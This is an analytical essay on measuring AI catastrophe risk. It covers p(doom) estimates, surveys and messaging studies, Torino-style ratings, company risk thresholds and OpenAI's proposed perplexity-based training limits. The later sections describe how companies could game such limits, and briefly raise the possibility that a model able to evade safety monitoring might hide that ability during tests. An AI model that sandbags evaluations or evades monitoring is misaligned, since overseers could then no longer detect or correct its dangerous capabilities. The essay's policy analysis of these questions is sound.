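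That setup makes the task harder than necessary, because luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference on the rare ones. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score. If every question is about an event that rare, about 1,100 are enough. Researchers could collect that many questions about unusual accidents and diseases, but the results would show only who judges those risks well, so the objection that AI is too different would remain.

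In her reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk, which invites the question of how much. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would increase it.

Hickman also argues that numbers let people compare how they would respond to new evidence. In one of her examples, a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic would raise that estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at 1 in 1,000 already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original estimate. Hickman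 doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried".

Her evidence from a real forecast is less relevant. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on February 24. The rising figure was useful, but this is one success, confirmed within weeks. A rising p(doom) means that opinion has changed, but no comparable event will show whether people had good reasons to change their minds.

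Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address AI risk through policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also think forecasts of nearer events, such as effects on jobs, can help. Whether a government should take costlier measures depends on how much evidence it needs before acting.

### How low the bar is

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. In 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded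 after launch, killing seven people. Price notes that eight billion lives are at stake with AI.

Price suggests the risk of a serious accident in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. But it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight for AI. It could be a year, a new model or the whole development of AI, and the choice would change the limit enormously. Whether a risk is acceptable is also a different question from whether it is worth investigating.

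A simple calculation gives a firmer bar. A measure is worth its cost when

probability > cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people, and count each life as worth $1 million, far less than US agencies usually assume. The harm is then $8 quadrillion. The costs and effects below are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
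|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | $1 billion | 1% | 0.00125% (1 in 80,000) |
| The same program, if it achieves much less | $1 billion | 0.001% | 1.25% |
| Long pause in AI development | $20 trillion | 50% | 0.5% |

The disagreement over p(doom) hardly affects the case for the first measure. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 300 times the probability needed to justify its cost, and the AI experts' 3% is 2,400 times that probability. The measure would still be worth its cost even if the experts' figure were a thousand times too high. Only the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is too low to justify it, and people gave that estimate after seeing a list of rare events.

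The bar for the pause, by contrast, lies between the two medians, so people should support it if they accept the experts' figure but not if they accept the superforecasters'. The second row also shows another limit of Price's argument. The bar depends on how well a measure works, which can be as uncertain as the risk itself. If a measure would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on development, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it.

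The principle also runs into trouble when the possible harm is enormous. If one counts all the people who might live in the future, the required probability becomes so low that almost any frightening story meets it. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", since a mugger could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that experts can help to separate serious warnings from wild ones, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That answer relies on figures that Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesses. Price doesn't need precise probabilities, but he does need some reason to think the figures are not millions of times too high.

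Each side says the burden of proof is on the other. Price puts it on people who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because those people are asking the state to limit others' freedom. Price himself cites criminal trials, in which the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so serious a harm. The two positions are compatible if the burden depends on the measure, so that a weak case can justify funding research but not a ban.

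Many experts seem to think that even an unlikely catastrophe can warrant concern. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

### An audience before and after a talk

If the exact figure matters little for many decisions, it helps to know whether people who change their figure also change their priorities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the Harvard audience whose average p(doom) was 50.5% at the start. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.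 About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This looks like a jump of 20 percentage points, but 61% of the participants didn't change their answer at all. Of the others, 29 raised it and six lowered it, and the average rose by about 6 points to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject moved further:

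| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts changed their answer, so the last row could easily be chance.

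The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest gains among those who had known only a little about the subject. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs on the arguments, but the results would look the same if a persuasive speaker had convinced them of something false.

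Agreement with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Before the event, 57% of participants put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 36% put it lower and still considered reducing it a global priority. Like Field's experts, many participants favored action without giving a high figure. The wider public may not need a high figure either. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement.

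The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering the same questions twice or sitting among worried people. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. Since everyone gave a probability, the survey can't show whether asking for one makes any difference.

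### Warnings about extinction and concern about present harms

The editorial in *Nature* expressed a common fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

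Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms, though years of coverage might have a different effect.

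Their result also provides little evidence about institutions, which have to divide limited money and staff between problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on agendas, funding and regulation are still an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

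Extinction warnings may also be a weak way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

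Most of them work for campaigning or communications organizations, so they judged messages by whether they would move people to act. A message about jobs could do that and still fail the test of attention in proportion to risk, because it could direct the public's attention to the smaller danger. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday concerns will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. This is plausible for rules that apply to AI companies in general, such as safety audits, but less so for rules aimed at a single harm, such as chatbots that endanger teenagers.

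None of these studies isolates the effect of stating a number, and no one appears to have published an experiment in which people are given the same warning about AI with and without a probability. The claims that p(doom) puts the public off and that it gets their attention therefore both rest on impressions.

### Figures from officials and company heads

Khan's 15% is a rare p(doom) from a senior official. It drew attention and puzzled experts, but nobody appears to have linked it to any decision by her agency, the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC deals with competition and consumer protection, so it is hard to see which of its decisions would have been different if her estimate had been 1% or 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor use her answer to argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policy makers then turn back into vague fears.

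Company heads have more direct control over the risk. In early 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building Grok, put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at about 20%. That September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go very badly. Both companies went on to develop more powerful models. This can be consistent with their estimates, because an executive who expects rivals to build the same systems less carefully could believe that stopping would raise the risk. The decision then depends on how much one company's choice changes the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

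The warning that reached governments most visibly contained no number. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares later used its wording in their survey. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the statement but praised it for being blunt and giving no figure.

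Even in this case, the statement's influence on decisions is hard to trace. The British government announced its AI Safety Summit about a week after the statement appeared and held it at Bletchley Park that November. But governments were also reacting to the release of GPT-4 and to other appeals from scientists, so the timing doesn't show that the statement led to the summit. The statement also didn't start a lasting public campaign. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

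## How a rating for AI catastrophe risk could be built

No official body appears to rate the catastrophe risk from AI the way astronomers rate asteroids. Trying to place one AI scenario on the Torino scale shows why this would be hard. One example is the scenario that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered in mid-2026, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

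| Input | Asteroid 2024 YR4 | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.1% at its peak, calculated from its orbit | 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly, in the median expert's judgment |
| Severity | About 8 megatons, calculated from its brightness and speed | More than 800 million deaths by definition, with no estimate of how many more |
| Date | December 22, 2032 | Any time up to 2030 |
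| Background rate, for the Palermo scale | One impact at least as large in about 176 years | None |

Levels 3 and 4 of the Torino scale begin at a probability of 1%. The experts' figure is far below 1% for slow AI progress and 1% for rapid progress. The level would therefore depend on a forecast of AI progress, and the Torino scale has no input for such a forecast.

For the Palermo scale, one could use a background rate from other disasters. Suppose a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity happens on average once in 1,000 years, which is a 0.4% chance over four years. The scenario's Palermo value is then log₁₀(0.08 ÷ 0.4) ≈ −0.7 with slow progress and log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ +0.4 with rapid progress. If the rate is once in 100,000 years, both values are 2 higher. Disasters of that size are too rare for us to tell from history which rate is right.

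The probabilities come from judgment because no theory predicts AI catastrophes the way the theory of gravity predicts asteroid impacts. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the usual engineering methods don't supply these probabilities either. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the known failure rates of its generators, breakers and lines. Nobody can divide a large AI model into parts like these, and the model may fail in ways its designers never listed.

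More data may not resolve the uncertainty about AI risk either. Astronomers knew that further observations would eventually push the asteroid 2024 YR4's probability of hitting Earth close to 0% or 100%. An estimate of AI risk could stay near 5% for decades, because the forecasters most and least worried about AI expect much the same events in the next few years.

Publishing a rating may also change AI risk, because the risk depends on how people respond, whereas an asteroid keeps to its orbit whatever level astronomers publish. Suppose that the true risk is 3% with strict government controls on AI and 20% without them, and that governments would impose the controls only if an official rating put the risk at 10% or more. Any rating of 10% or more would then lower the risk to 3%, and any lower rating would leave it at 20%, so no single published number would be right. The raters can avoid this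 problem by publishing both figures, each with the policy it assumes.

A rating for nuclear war would have most of the same gaps. Nuclear-armed states have never attacked each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no background rate. Physicists can model the blast and fallout, but not a leader's decision to launch. Natural pandemics are easier to rate. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which gives epidemiologists a rough rate, and once a virus is spreading they can measure how deadly it is within months. There is no such record for pandemics caused by engineered viruses. In all these cases, people can change the risk by negotiating, striking first or staying at home.

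### Ratings and thresholds that already exist

The framework that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025 rates one AI system at a time, just as the Torino scale rates one object at a time. Assessors start with the system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, along with any test results. They trace the paths by which the system could harm society, and assign each path a likelihood band and one of six severity levels. A workbook combines the results into a report card, and assessors record their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

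Each band can span a factor of ten, which avoids false precision, but the uncertainty multiplies with each step on a path to disaster. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10% given the steps before it, the probability of the whole path could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 0.1%. This thousandfold range comes from the lack of failure data, and it would remain if the ratings were presented as a report card.

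Thresholds for intolerable risk avoid the need for an overall rating, because they only have to show whether a system has crossed a line. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments on how to set these thresholds. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The inputs for setting thresholds include capability tests and a comparison with what people could already do without the model. The paper also recommends a margin of safety, so that a company stops some way before the point it thinks is dangerous.

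Other researchers had argued that thresholds should be based on risk itself, meaning likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues replied that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters might give only a very broad range, which would make a poor threshold. Most companies therefore base thresholds on capability, which Raman and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon is less dangerous if the company blocks such requests and more dangerous if thieves copy it and remove the safeguards, but its capability is the same in both cases.

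Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of thresholds that the company calls a voluntary framework. One threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met this threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who hears only that Anthropic "met the threshold" can't tell whether this describes the present or a forecast. Hurricane categories and Torino levels don't have this ambiguity, since a category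 describes a storm's wind and a Torino level describes a possible future impact.

Anthropic also interprets and revises its own thresholds. Three new versions of its policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Outsiders can follow the changes because Anthropic publishes them, but they can't hold the company to thresholds it is free to change.

The Swiss business school IMD rates AI as a whole with an AI Safety Clock, on which midnight stands for AI beyond human control. IMD started the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 20 minutes a year later. To set it, the team considers how sophisticated and autonomous AI is and how closely it is connected to physical systems. The clock covers one danger, so its settings are easier to compare over time than those of the Doomsday Clock, but a minute still has no defined probability or severity.

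*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, gives each of 24 risks two figures instead of a single rating. These are an average severity from 1 to 5 and a probability of catastrophe within five years. Both come from the probabilities experts assigned to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The two highest-rated risks were "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, and "competitive dynamics", the pressure to release AI too early. Both had an average severity of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance, but the second figure is needed because average severity alone would hide even a real difference.

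The study also estimates that if organizations took practical steps to reduce the risks, the number with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall from 18 to five, though all 24 risks would stay above 5%. These figures depend on the definition of catastrophe, which puts more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy at the same level. The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

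A reader also cannot combine the 24 ratings into one, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between companies could make every other risk worse. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if most of the catastrophes had a shared cause, the total might be little higher than the 21.5% for the largest risk.

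### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based on something companies can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then

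log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Developers also call this score the pretraining loss, because they measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. There, the model practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing well.

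According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than safety methods. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

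OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) objected to the units, pointing out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −100 for both. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.8, so the second looks closer to the limit even though it is no better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and dividing by the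 number of characters instead of tokens would do it. Companies would also have to use the same test text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious problem on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but objected that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

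| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *General capability and capabilities generally* notes that the size of the capability score's steps depends on modeling assumptions, so a 15-point gain may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. But Kaplan's argument depends only on the order of the models, and a rise from 127 to 149 at the same loss is hard to dismiss.

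In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. He studied 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their perplexity for differences in tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two-thirds. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. The slowdown could also be smaller than he estimates, because the models he studied were developed without a limit. Under one, companies could no longer improve the first stage of training and would probably put more money and staff into the second.

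### How companies could get around the limit

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a limit on capability gives them a reason to make their models score worse. They could easily do this with perplexity. If a model gives a probability of zero to any token that then appears, its perplexity is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have the worst possible score.

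An auditor would notice infinite perplexity, but a company could manipulate the score more subtly. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that a model's loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple. Neither tested this on a real model.

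A company could also follow the rule exactly and defeat its purpose by relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this may make models more likely to behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and Ifeng reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's company has a commercial interest in which limits its rivals accept, but he supported his main objection with figures that others can check.

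Something similar has already happened to limits based on computing power. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Ifeng, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some of the world's most capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* had warned that computing power was becoming a less reliable guide to capability and that governments might need to review such measures periodically. Similarly, if models with a given perplexity gain about seven points a year, a perplexity limit would have to become stricter every year to keep capability constant.

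### Capability is not danger

Even a perplexity score that no one could manipulate would measure capability, not danger. A model in a secure laboratory has the same perplexity as a copy that criminals have stolen. The score also doesn't give the probability or severity of any disaster, which are the inputs the Torino scale uses.

How the score relates to specific abilities is also unknown. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

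Perplexity still has an advantage over p(doom) as a basis for rules because developers can calculate it from test text without agreeing on the chance of extinction. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called it a natural measure to track. But agreeing on the measure only postpones the argument about danger, because companies that think the risk is 0.4% will want a different limit from companies that think it is 20%.

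Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that he also wants independent auditors inside the companies. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring comes closest to measuring danger, since a model that people can't monitor could do harm before anyone stopped it. But a model with that ability might also game the test by hiding it.

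### One risk in four formats

An organization could instead ask a panel of experts for probabilities and publish them as a rating. How useful the result is depends heavily on its format. Suppose a panel considers disasters caused by AI while a parliament debates a law that would require licenses for the most powerful models. The figures below are invented:

| Outcome | By 2030, no law | By 2030, with the law | By 2040, no law | By 2040, with the law |
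|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million deaths | 1% | 0.8% | 6% | 2% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | 0.1% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.5% |

The panel thinks the law has an even chance of passing, so its overall probability of at least 10 million deaths by 2040 is 4%. It could publish only that figure. It could also rate the risk as level 3 out of 5, by averaging a likelihood score of 1 and a severity score of 5, and publish the level with or without those components. Each format allows different uses:

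| Format | Legislator | Journalist | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4%" | Can see that the risk is not negligible, but can't judge the law | Has a simple headline, but may mistake the figure for a yearly risk or the chance of extinction | Can't compare it with other forecasts without the exact question |
| "Level 3" | Can apply a rule that someone has already tied to level 3 | Can report when the level changes, but may describe 3 out of 5 as a moderate risk | Can do very little |
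| "Level 3 (likelihood 1, severity 5)" | Can see that the risk is unlikely but extreme | Can explain why an unlikely event rates a 3 | Can check how the panel combined the scores |
| The full table | Can compare the law's benefits with its costs | Has to choose which figure to report | Can check the figures for consistency and calculate expected loss |

Only the full table shows what the law would achieve. Counting each disaster at the minimum for its row, expected deaths by 2040 without the law are

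1% × 1 billion + (6% − 1%) × 10 million = 10.5 million

With the law they are

0.5% × 1 billion + (2% − 0.5%) × 10 million = 5.15 million

Cutting the chance of a billion deaths from 1% to 0.5% accounts for 5 million of the 5.35 million expected deaths that the law prevents. A journalist would probably report the drop from 6% to 2% instead, which looks more impressive.

A researcher can also check the table for contradictions, which isn't possible with the single figure of 4%. A billion deaths can't be more likely than 10 million, and a disaster by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2040.

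The panel has to word its questions carefully, or the comparison between policies will be misleading. If experts think parliament would pass the law only after a frightening accident, they may give a higher risk "with the law" because the accident would be a sign of danger. The law would then look harmful even if it reduced the risk. The panel should instead ask how high the risk would be if parliament passed the law next month, with everything else as it is now.

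A table is also more work for both experts and readers. Experts have to supply eight probabilities when even one is mostly guesswork. Mulligan and Chapman thought the public needed a one-dimensional scale, and many people would probably skip a table like this one. The panel could put the level and its components in the headline and the table directly below, so that a reporter who quotes the level also has the table in front of them. No one appears to have compared these formats for an AI risk.

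### Rules for designing a rating

Experience with other ratings suggests eight rules for an AI rating. Experiments or field studies of other hazards support three of them. The other five rest on arguments, some of them strong.

| Rule | Tested or argued? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the outcome and the horizon | Argued | Experts' answers change greatly with both, but nobody has tested whether readers judge risks better when a rating fixes them |
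| Show the components | Tested on hurricane warnings | People identified the main hazard more often; the effect on evacuation plans was less clear |
| Put a number beside any verbal level | Tested on climate reports | Readers' interpretations came closer to the intended probabilities |
| Publish the rule for setting the rating | Argued | The terrorism colors lacked one and lost public trust, but they had other faults too |
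| Tie each level to named people's actions | Partly tested on air pollution | Alerts that came with advice changed behavior, but the studies didn't isolate the advice |
| Say beforehand how the number may move | Argued | People expect a rising forecast to keep rising; nobody has tested whether a notice corrects this |
| Give a separate figure for each policy | Argued | A single figure can become wrong because people act on it |
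| Have outsiders measure what a limit depends on | Argued | Companies under a limit have a reason to make their models look weaker |

A rating can cover the time until a fixed date or a rolling period, such as the next ten years. If the yearly risk stays at 0.5%, a rating for "by the end of 2040" falls from about 6.8% at the beginning of 2027 to about 2.5% at the beginning of 2036, while a rating for "the next ten years" stays at 4.9%. A panel could publish both, since the fixed date is better for scoring forecasters, because everyone knows when the question closes, and the rolling period is better for showing whether the world is getting safer.

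For a rating based on judgment, publishing the rule means publishing the exact questions, how the panel chose its members, and every member's estimates, without names. Readers could then see whether a result of 5% comes from general agreement or from a few very high estimates, and could recalculate it with another kind of average.

Saying how the number may move would also give outsiders a way to check a panel without waiting for a catastrophe. Like a sound impact probability, a sound figure for a fixed date equals the average of its possible later values. A panel that now says 1% might announce a 20% chance that new evidence will raise its estimate to 3%, and an 80% chance that the estimate will fall to 0.5%:

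0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

If the estimate then rose every year for ten years, critics could fairly say that the panel had been too slow to react to the evidence. A panel that revised its figures sensibly could still be wrong about the risk if it started from a bad estimate.

Two of the rules conflict. Tying a level to an action, such as a halt in training, makes the rating matter, but it also gives companies and governments a reason to influence it. WHO faced suspicions of such influence in 2009, when its top pandemic phase triggered vaccine contracts. Independent measurement would reduce the problem for a quantity like perplexity, because an auditor could run the test, but an auditor couldn't check a panel's probabilities this way. A safer arrangement would tie costly actions to limits on things that outsiders can measure, with a margin of safety, and use the panel's estimates to decide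 how strict the limits should be.
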